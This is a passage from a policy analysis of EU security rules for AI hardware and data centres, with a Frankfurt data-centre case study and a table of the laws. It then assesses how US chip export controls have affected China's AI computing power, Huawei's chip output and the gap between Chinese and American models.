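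In October 2024 the Commission added detailed rules for cloud and data-centre providers. A provider that buys servers must set security requirements for them, get a description of their components, arrange security updates for their whole working life and have a method for checking them on delivery. It should also consider whether it can buy from more than one source. This last provision has little effect on purchases of AI chips, because a provider whose customers write their programs for Nvidia's software can comply and still buy only from Nvidia.

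The supplier duties in Article 21 concern "direct" suppliers. If a German operator buys its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, it has to look into that manufacturer's security practices. Nvidia is one step further up the supply chain, and TSMC and the memory makers are further up still. The operator can use its contract to pass demands up the chain, but a medium-sized European company has little chance of dictating terms to TSMC.

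Some AI data centres fall outside NIS2's definition of a data-centre provider, which excludes facilities that a company runs only for its own purposes. For example, a start-up that builds a cluster in Sweden to train its own models is not a data-centre provider. It may count as a cloud provider if it later sells access to those models, and a company that NIS2 already covers because of another business must protect all the systems it uses for its services. But a cluster used only for training could fall outside NIS2 altogether, even if it has more computing power than a commercial data centre that the directive covers.

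The rules also cover chip manufacturers, as makers of computer, electronic and optical products. Infineon, for example, has to protect the networks that run its German factories. This duty is meant to keep the factories secure and running, and it sets no security requirements for the chips themselves. It also doesn't apply to Nvidia's operations in California or TSMC's in Taiwan.

### Joint risk assessments and late national laws

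Individual operators can't investigate a whole supply chain, so Article 22 lets governments do it together. The Cooperation Group, made up of the member states, the Commission and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, may assess the supply chains of critical products that the Commission has selected. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 81 to 90* lists non-technical risks that fit AI chips well, including a foreign state's undue influence over a supplier, hidden back doors, and supply disruptions that affect customers who depend on one provider.

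The group has not chosen AI chips for assessment so far. In February 2026 it published a general toolbox for supply-chain security with two assessments, one of connected and automated vehicles and one of detection equipment used at borders and customs, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU launches ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026). An assessment does not ban anything by itself, but operators must take its results into account when managing supplier risks.

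NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, and many countries missed the 17 October 2024 deadline for adopting them. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025, almost 14 months late. Until a country has such a law, its regulator generally can't fine a private data centre for ignoring the directive, because a directive can't directly impose duties on a private company.

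One country's delay can affect hardware in another, because cloud and data-centre providers answer mainly to the authorities of the state where they have their main establishment. A company that makes its security decisions in Dublin and runs a data centre in Frankfurt would answer mainly to the Irish authorities for both sites.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2, when some member states had not yet put the original directive into law. According to the Commission's *Cybersecurity package*, the changes would clarify the directive's scope and reduce the burden on 28,700 companies. They would also extend the directive's coverage of submarine data cables.

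### Physical resilience and the exception for data centres

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (2022/2557) covers threats such as sabotage, floods and terrorism. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the organisations in 11 sectors whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services. A hospital or grid operator identified in this way must assess its risks, protect its buildings and plan how to recover from an incident. When planning its recovery, it must consider alternative supply chains. This requirement is the closest EU security law comes to a duty to keep hardware available.

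Digital infrastructure is one of the 11 sectors, so a government can identify a data centre as critical. Article 8 exempts the data centre from nearly all the provisions that follow, including those on risk assessment, protective measures and inspections. According to the preamble to NIS2, this is because digital infrastructure consists essentially of network and information systems, which NIS2 already requires operators to protect physically. Banks and financial markets have the same exemption.

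The exemption therefore makes little difference to physical security. It matters more for recovery, because NIS2 requires continuity planning but doesn't specifically mention alternative supply chains. Member states may impose stricter national rules on critical data centres. Once a data centre is identified as critical, NIS2 applies to it whatever its size.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of an AI chip

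Unlike NIS2, which binds operators, the Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) binds manufacturers, wherever they are based. The act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors and smartwatches as examples. An AI accelerator card sold in Munich also qualifies, because it exchanges data with the server it sits in.

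From 11 December 2027 the maker of an ordinary accelerator will have to:

- assess the product's security risks and design it to deal with them;
- sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings;
- protect its firmware and data against unauthorised changes;
- list the main components of its software;
- fix flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

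For most products, manufacturers assess their own compliance with the act. The act puts microprocessors, programmable chips and application-specific chips in a class of "important" products if they have security-related functions. Their makers can assess themselves only if they follow recognised European standards, and otherwise need an outside assessor. Makers of tamper-resistant processors always need an outside assessor.

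The list does not mention graphics processors or AI accelerators. A product's class depends on its core function, and customers buy an accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 for its arithmetic, so self-assessment looks more likely for an ordinary accelerator. One could still argue that the H100 has security-related functions, because it has a secret identity key and can encrypt data while it works. The substantive requirements would be the same with or without self-assessment.

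Few standards support the Cyber Resilience Act so far. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. If the standards for security processors are not ready in time, the processors' makers will have to wait for outside assessors.

Manufacturers must already report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times, they have had 24 hours after learning of such a flaw to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident that affects a product's security.

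These reports are required only after an actual attack. Researchers discovered the Meltdown flaw in Intel's processors before anyone was known to have exploited it, so the 24-hour deadline would not have applied. The duty to fix flaws would still have applied to products within its scope. A paper assessment is unlikely to catch such a flaw before sale, since Intel's own engineers had missed it for years.

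The act also leaves out a good deal of AI hardware:

- **Older equipment.** The design rules do not apply to products that reached the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty does cover older products.
- **Identical spare parts.** A replacement module built to the same specification as the original is exempt, so a data centre could still be installing chips outside the design rules in 2029.
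- **Chips that nobody sells.** A cloud company that designs its own chips and only rents out their computing power may never place them on the market in the legal sense.

*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) describes cybersecurity as becoming a condition for selling digital products in Europe. That condition takes effect for AI servers after several years of very heavy buying.

### The AI Act and the protection of models

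Article 55 of the AI Act is the only provision in force that links advanced AI models to the security of the machines they run on. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. These providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

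A cluster of 2,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would reach the threshold in about five months. The cluster's operator would have no duty under Article 55, which binds the company that provides the model. If that company rents its computing power, it has to secure the infrastructure through its contract with the data centre. Article 55 also reaches further than NIS2 in one respect, because an American developer that offers its model in the EU has to protect the model's infrastructure even if the servers are in Texas.

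The law does not define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives some detail. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to protecting unreleased model weights against outside attackers and insiders. The recommended measures include a register of the devices that store the weights, encryption, limits on physical access and, where appropriate, chips that protect data during processing. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that its security is adequate.

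All this is mainly meant to stop someone from stealing or misusing the model. It gives the developer a reason to worry about a back door in a chip, through which the weights could leak, but no comparable reason to worry about whether the hospital that shares the building can keep its systems running.

The AI Act separately sets cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used as safety components in electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. These requirements concern the AI system more than the hardware it runs on, and lawmakers have postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most such systems, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) reports, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

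### From the 5G toolbox to binding bans

A supplier can meet every technical standard and still be subject to pressure from its government. The EU first dealt with this problem in mobile networks. In January 2020 member states agreed on the 5G toolbox, a set of measures that includes restricting high-risk suppliers and avoiding dependence on any single supplier. The toolbox is voluntary, and by June 2023 only ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. In July 2024 Germany and its mobile operators agreed that the operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from their core networks by the end of 2026.

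On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed to make such restrictions binding and to extend them well beyond telecoms. The proposal would replace the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up voluntary security certificates for digital products. Energy, transport and cloud computing are among the sectors it would cover, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act* (2026). As first drafted, it would work in four steps:

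1. The Commission or at least three member states request a joint risk assessment of a supply chain.
2. The Commission identifies the "key assets" in that chain, meaning the equipment whose failure or misuse would do the most harm.
3. It publishes a list of high-risk suppliers.
4. It forbids operators under NIS2 to use those suppliers' components in key assets, after a transition period.

Where a full ban would go too far, the Commission could impose milder measures. The law firm Cobalt mentions independent audits, limits on sending data abroad, staff vetting and a duty to buy from several suppliers. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that, for mobile networks, the draft allows at most 36 months to remove listed suppliers' components from key assets.

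The draft would also have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns and treat suppliers under their control as high-risk. Control included indirect ownership or having executive management in the country. At the end of November 2026, the member states reportedly dropped this power because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. According to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), they kept the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU would lose influence by not naming its adversaries.

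The practical drawback may be larger than the diplomatic one. If the EU has to assess suppliers one at a time, a banned manufacturer could try to sell through a new subsidiary that isn't yet on the list. The US Entity List has the same weakness. How well the final law prevents this will depend on whether a listing also covers a supplier's affiliates.

The proposal's legal basis is also in dispute. The Commission relies on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, and different national bans on the same equipment fragment that market. National security, however, remains the responsibility of the member states. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records that several governments had asked the Council's lawyers to examine the legal basis, and that several had reservations about the mechanism for identifying high-risk suppliers.

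In 2022 the Estonian telecoms company Elisa Eesti applied to use Huawei equipment, which the authorities judged a risk to national security. In the pending court case, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta has advised the Court of Justice of the EU that a member state may exclude equipment on this ground if the measure is proportionate. According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), the opinion supports governments that doubt the EU's power to act. Dropping the designation of countries would not remove this doubt, because the Commission would still decide whether a particular company threatens security.

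The proposal is some way from becoming law. Under a provisional timetable from April, the European Parliament's industry committee would vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*, 2026). Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text. If the law took effect at the end of 2027 and the Commission listed its first suppliers a year later, mobile operators could keep the affected equipment until late 2031. In *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026), Clifford Chance advises companies to review their supply chains now but considers it too early to change their operations.

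Even in its original form, the proposal would have done little about AI chips, because nearly all the leading ones in European data centres come from American companies and the debate has been about China. In an AI data centre, the proposal would mostly affect the equipment around the chips, such as network switches, batteries and power converters.

### The proposed law on cloud and AI infrastructure

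On 3 June 2026, the Commission presented another proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, which deals with dependence on American technology. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the act aims to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its reliance on foreign cloud and AI providers. It would speed up data centre construction, partly through special zones, and set four assurance levels for the cloud services that public bodies buy.

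The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act could matter to a public hospital choosing a cloud provider. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the objection of a trade association whose members include large American technology companies. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, predicting that the Act will preserve the status quo because its legal threshold excludes much of what the public sector does.

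The assurance levels apply to cloud services, and changing cloud provider would not change who supplies most of the hardware. A hospital that moved from Microsoft to a French provider would very likely still depend on Nvidia's chips, and the French provider could still buy them only if US licensing rules allowed it.

### A data centre in Frankfurt

Suppose the German data-centre operator uses its 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to serve a hospital network, which runs its patient records and scan analysis there, and an AI developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. The chips are American, the servers came from Taiwan in 2026, and the backup batteries are Chinese.

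The operator falls under NIS2, so it has to secure the building, the power supply and the servers, and assess its direct suppliers. The German government may also identify the site as critical, but the Critical Entities Resilience Directive would add almost no duties for the operator.

**The hospital network** also falls under NIS2, and the operator is its direct supplier. If Germany has identified the network as a critical entity, it needs a recovery plan that considers other sources of supply. It could arrange to move its records to a second data centre, but finding spare AI chips for the scan analysis could be much harder.

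The design rules in the Cyber Resilience Act do not cover the servers, which went on sale before those rules applied. Their Taiwanese manufacturer must still report flaws that attackers are exploiting, including flaws in the firmware. NIS2 requires the operator to keep the firmware up to date.

The chips came to Europe inside those servers, so the server maker has the manufacturer's duties for the finished product. Nvidia also has duties for any chips or cards it sells separately in the EU. No European law requires anyone to inspect the factories where TSMC made the processors or to compare the finished silicon with its design.

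The battery units count as products with digital elements under the Cyber Resilience Act if they connect to a network, for example to let the manufacturer monitor them from China. NIS2 requires the operator to control that remote access. A simple transformer with no data connection falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, though the operator still has to plan for its failure. None of the EU laws described here bars the operator from buying either product from a Chinese company. The revised Cybersecurity Act could change that if the Commission listed the manufacturer and treated power equipment as a key asset.

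Article 55 makes the AI developer responsible for securing the model weights. The developer will probably want locked cages, a record of who enters the hall and a say in how the operator destroys old disks. The hospital benefits from these precautions only where it shares equipment or space with the developer.

These laws impose no duty to supply hardware. If the United States stopped exports of replacement chips during a trade dispute, Nvidia would not be obliged under these laws to deliver them, and the operator would have to manage the consequences under its continuity plan.

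### Overlapping duties and gaps

Suppose attackers exploit an unknown flaw in the servers' remote management system, shut down the data centre for six hours and copy patient records and model weights. The server maker reports the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act. The operator and the hospital network each report the incident under NIS2. The hospital network also notifies the data protection authority within 72 hours, and the AI developer reports the theft to the EU's AI Office, within five days if it follows the code of practice. The four organisations file five sets of reports in total, several of them while their technical staff are still trying to restart the servers.

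In *Revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom complains that a single incident can require up to six parallel reports, and calls for one report, in one format, to one place. It also points out that the Commission presented the new Cybersecurity Act as simplification and then published 270 pages of new or amended provisions. The telecoms association Connect Europe (2026) likewise asks lawmakers to avoid duplication in the cloud proposal. Governments have accepted part of the complaint. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a common position on 21 October to streamline cyber reporting, and the Commission has proposed a single entry point for reports.

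Security officials worry more about the risks the rules don't cover. In September 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency warned operators of critical infrastructure about products that send data to China or allow remote management from there, regardless of their technical quality. The Commission similarly argues, in its account of the January 2026 package, that supply-chain security now also concerns dependence on suppliers and foreign interference.

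Both complaints can be true, because the rules mostly overlap after an incident and mostly leave gaps before a purchase. A single reporting form would free staff to deal with the attack without reducing security. Bitkom's other requests would weaken security. It notes that the new act might not apply to products made outside the EU by companies that NIS2 does not bind, which would put European manufacturers at a disadvantage. It proposes exempting European makers of electronics, electrical equipment and machinery as well. That would make competition fairer, but the act would cover fewer products. The Commission could instead apply the same restrictions to imported products.

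The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Law or measure | Whom it binds | What it requires of hardware | Does it reach an AI data centre? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Operators in 18 sectors | Secure purchase, maintenance and physical protection; checks on direct suppliers | Yes, if it serves customers; perhaps not if its owner only trains its own models | In force through national laws, many of them late |
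| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Critical entities that governments identify | Physical protection and recovery plans | Barely, because Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure | In force; identification was due by July 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Secure design, updates and reports of exploited flaws | Through the products it buys | Reporting since September 2026; full application in December 2027 |
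| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate security for the model's physical infrastructure | Only if it hosts such a model, and through the provider | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| 5G toolbox | Nobody; it advises governments | Limits on high-risk suppliers in mobile networks | No | Voluntary since 2020 |
| Revised Cybersecurity Act | Operators under NIS2 | Removal of listed suppliers' components from key assets | Possibly, mainly for equipment around the chips | Proposed; Parliament has yet to vote |
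| Cloud and AI Development Act | Mainly public bodies that buy cloud services | Assurance levels for services, with little direct effect on chips | Yes, if it sells cloud services to public bodies | Proposed in June 2026 |

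## What the controls have done to China's computing power

In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad US chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That October, BIS described the narrower aim of making it harder for China to buy advanced chips, manufacture its own and build supercomputers, because the Chinese military could use them. Lutnick later said he wanted to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which conflicts with the earlier aims because it requires selling them chips.

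The controls could succeed by leaving China with fewer AI chips, making its computing power more expensive, or delaying its best models. The number of chips is the easiest of these to measure, but CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI, not primarily semiconductors. On that view, a Chinese developer that trained an equally good model on half as many chips would have defeated the policy.

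### China's share of AI computing power

Researchers usually measure AI computing power in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates where AI chips end up from customs records and Chinese production figures. Its *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

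ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the sources one by one, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

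The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. Company filings support the figures for legal purchases and for much of Chinese production. For smuggling and rentals, the author guessed a range for each input and had a computer draw 200,000 random combinations. News of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips raised the median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A colleague separately estimated how much computing power Chinese developers would need to train and run their models and reached nearly the same total, though the ranges are so wide that the agreement could be partly luck.

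Published estimates of China's share differ mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese customers' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Without those, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.36 million, or 7% of the world total. Including smuggled chips but not rented ones gives 9%, close to the customs-based estimate.

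China's official figure for its computing power in June 2025 was 788 exaflops, or 788 million trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). That equals about 800,000 H100s, less than half of what ChinaTalk counts inside China, though ChinaTalk's count is more recent and the official one may omit smuggled chips.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. The think tank CFR also estimated 4% for 2026, although it assumed that Huawei would make two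 million chips.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have been badly wrong before. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites testimony to Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates the number at 800,000, although many of those chips contained processor dies from TSMC.

Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, half the speed of the H100 that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its TPP is therefore about 8,000, compared with 15,832 for the H200s that BIS has approved for China. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend.

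Computing power is also more expensive for buyers who have to use Huawei's chips. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia's chip buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth, so Huawei's disadvantage is smaller for running models than for training them. Huawei's chips probably do worse than this in practice, because its programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's.

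By the same measure, the 950 is slower than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, which ChinaTalk's conversion puts at about 77% of an H100's speed. The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and Huawei cut them to about 400 for the 950. Epoch AI says the likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work. TSMC made many of the dies for the 910C, but Huawei now has to rely much more on SMIC.

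Huawei gave up speed to get smaller chips that it could make in quantity. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially with area. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work but only 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones. A wafer would give about 60 good dies of the smaller size and 19 of the larger.

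### Why memory sets the limit

SMIC could probably make more processor dies than Huawei can use. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. At 60 good dies per wafer and two dies per chip, 20,000 wafers would yield 600,000 chips a month before losses in packaging. Other designers, including Cambricon, also need those wafers. Cambricon aims to make half a million AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware.

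High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower, ordinary memory, which is why Huawei sells them for processing prompts and not for generating answers. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of this memory before the US memory controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year.

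If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory and pairs 2.7 times as much computing power with each gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's faster chips would widen the gap in computing power per gigabyte to 9 times, so Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

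The estimate for smuggled memory is weak. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls it speculative. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

### The gap between models

The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, but its lead in models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, a US government testing centre, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

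Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. Both results can be right, because if the top score on a test rises by 4% a year, a 2.7% lead equals eight months of progress.

The estimated gap in months also depends on the method. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that using the American model with the next higher or next lower score biases the estimate in opposite directions, and prefers fitting a smooth curve to each country's results. All these comparisons use released models, so they miss whatever developers keep in-house.

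### How Chinese developers have responded

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it restricted access for paying developers, presumably because it lacked the chips to serve them. AI Frontiers also cites a Tencent executive who warned that shortages could slow the use of AI in China. Both companies would benefit from looser controls, so DeepSeek's restriction on paying customers is more persuasive evidence than either statement.

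Media reports in 2025 suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle. State-owned telecoms companies had bought many of them and were running their data centres badly. China therefore seems to be short of good chips in well-run clusters.

One response was to train models with less arithmetic. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so each token takes roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would take if the model used them all. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) find that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted towards such methods, including ways to compress models and run them more efficiently. American developers can use the same methods on more chips, so efficiency alone doesn't close the gap.

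Switching to Chinese chips has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Running finished models is easier, and Tencent said in November 2026 that domestic chips support this work in its cloud (Hart, 2026, *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100*). *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI* (Cao, 2026) reports that large Chinese technology companies are also turning to custom chips built for narrower tasks.

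According to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), DeepSeek now plans to put 160,000 Ascend 950s in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950s that Epoch AI estimates will be made this year, and they would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. The Chinese government's target is 9,800 exaflops by 2030. If the target assumes calculations with 16-bit numbers, like the official figure for 2025, it equals about 10 million H100s, less than half the computing power of the chips Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 alone.

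The largest source in ChinaTalk's count is chips rented abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that these chips suit large training runs, because sending data to and from China causes delays. That objection looks weak, since chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre. The November 2026 rule on rentals is a greater obstacle.

### China without the controls

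None of these figures shows how much computing power China would have had without the controls. The Chinese government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made technological self-reliance a priority in its five-year plans, so Huawei would have received support anyway. Restricted chips also reached China despite the controls. Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of China's computing power to smuggling, and Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. BIS also changed the rules so often that no single policy lasted long enough for a clean test of its effect.

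A simple way to estimate what China would have had without the controls is to assume that it kept its old share of the market. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had recently brought in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese buyers had received 20% of the 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have four million, compared with the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk finds inside China. On this estimate the controls cut China's stock by more than half. But American cloud companies have greatly increased their spending since then, so China's share might have fallen even without the controls. If it had fallen to 10%, China would have two million, and the controls would have made almost no difference to its stock.

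AI Frontiers bases its comparison on one EUV scanner, which SMIC would have received in 2019 if the Dutch licence had not lapsed. In its scenario, SMIC would then have bought more scanners, attracted more state money and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The first step is well documented, but the last is doubtful because Samsung and Intel both have EUV scanners and still trail far behind TSMC.

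Jin and colleagues compare Chinese and American programmers around the dates of major US policy changes. They count "forks", copies of a program that developers make to modify it. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese-linked language-model project and by 0.012 per American-linked one, a difference of 0.131. Attributing that difference to the controls assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. But ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and OpenAI did not offer it in China, so Chinese developers had another reason to turn to open models. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association rather than proof of cause.

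Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* asks a question about the future: what would happen if Washington stopped the leaks? The research firm compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. It estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and rentals, together with an end to H200 sales, would raise the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough check:

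1. If the American total stays the same, the ratio doubles when the Chinese total halves.
2. Smuggled and rented chips make up 1.48 million of ChinaTalk's 2.84 million, or 52%.
3. Without them, Chinese companies would have 1.36 million, and a ratio of 6 would rise to about 12.5.
4. At the low ends of the ranges for smuggling and rentals, the ratio would rise only to about 9.5. At the high ends it would reach about 20.

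The middle figure fits Rhodium Group's estimate well if enforcement could remove chips already smuggled into China. If those chips kept running and only the rentals ended, the ratio would be about 9. A doubling by 2027 is therefore plausible only if Chinese companies do not yet have most of the computing power they expect to have by then.

Rhodium Group's figures for 2030 depend heavily on how fast Chinese factories increase production. Under strict enforcement, the ratio is 17 if production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. Under a looser policy that lets Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers, the ratio is 5 with slow growth and 3 with fast growth.

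### Whether the lead matters for security

David Feith, a former US official, argues in testimony published by the Hudson Institute that computing power is likely to decide the competition in AI, and that the controls help to keep China behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar view. As Rhodium Group describes it, the company believes that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which could give the leader a lasting advantage. Anthropic also wants limits on the speed of AI development and argues that the United States can afford them only if China slows down too. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.)

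The figures for Huawei and Liang's complaints support this position. The seven-month gap in models is weak evidence against it, even though a large advantage in chips has produced only a short delay, because about half of the computing power that Chinese developers use comes from smuggling and rentals. Their models show what they can do under leaky controls, but are little evidence of how they would fare under strict ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese developers of training models on the answers of American ones, which would narrow the gap without extra chips.

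*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) offers better evidence against the position. It examines how much computing power developers needed to invent important methods, and concludes that hardware controls are unlikely to slow such progress in rival countries. Chinese researchers could keep finding better methods even with far fewer chips, though they would still need large clusters to apply them at full scale.

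The value of a few months also depends on what a government can do with them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) accepts that sacrifices for a year's lead could be rational if the lead brought decisive benefits, such as a military breakthrough. If Anthropic is right about AI that builds its successors, seven months could matter a great deal. If progress stays gradual, the controls mean only that China gets the same abilities seven months later.

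### Self-sufficiency and the cost to American companies

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the best-known opponent of tighter controls, argues that they push China to develop its own chips faster and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. A Brookings commentary cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by making engineers learn to manage with less.

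Sales in China support Huang's argument. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, after US restrictions on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's exports. Huawei's Eric Xu has since said that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei is also exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

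IFP replies that more American sales would do little to hold Huawei back, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and the Chinese government can reserve customers for it by restricting imports. Epoch AI's figures support the claim about Huawei's output, and Beijing's limits on the H200 support the claim about imports. This evidence also suggests treating the controls on chips separately from those on chipmaking tools and memory. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while the controls on tools and memory stop it from supplying many of them.

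Those restrictions have also pushed Huawei towards equipment that the United States controls less tightly. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into a chip without EUV. Besi, a Dutch company, makes machines for bonding chips in this way. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers' share of Besi's sales rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei's first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits.

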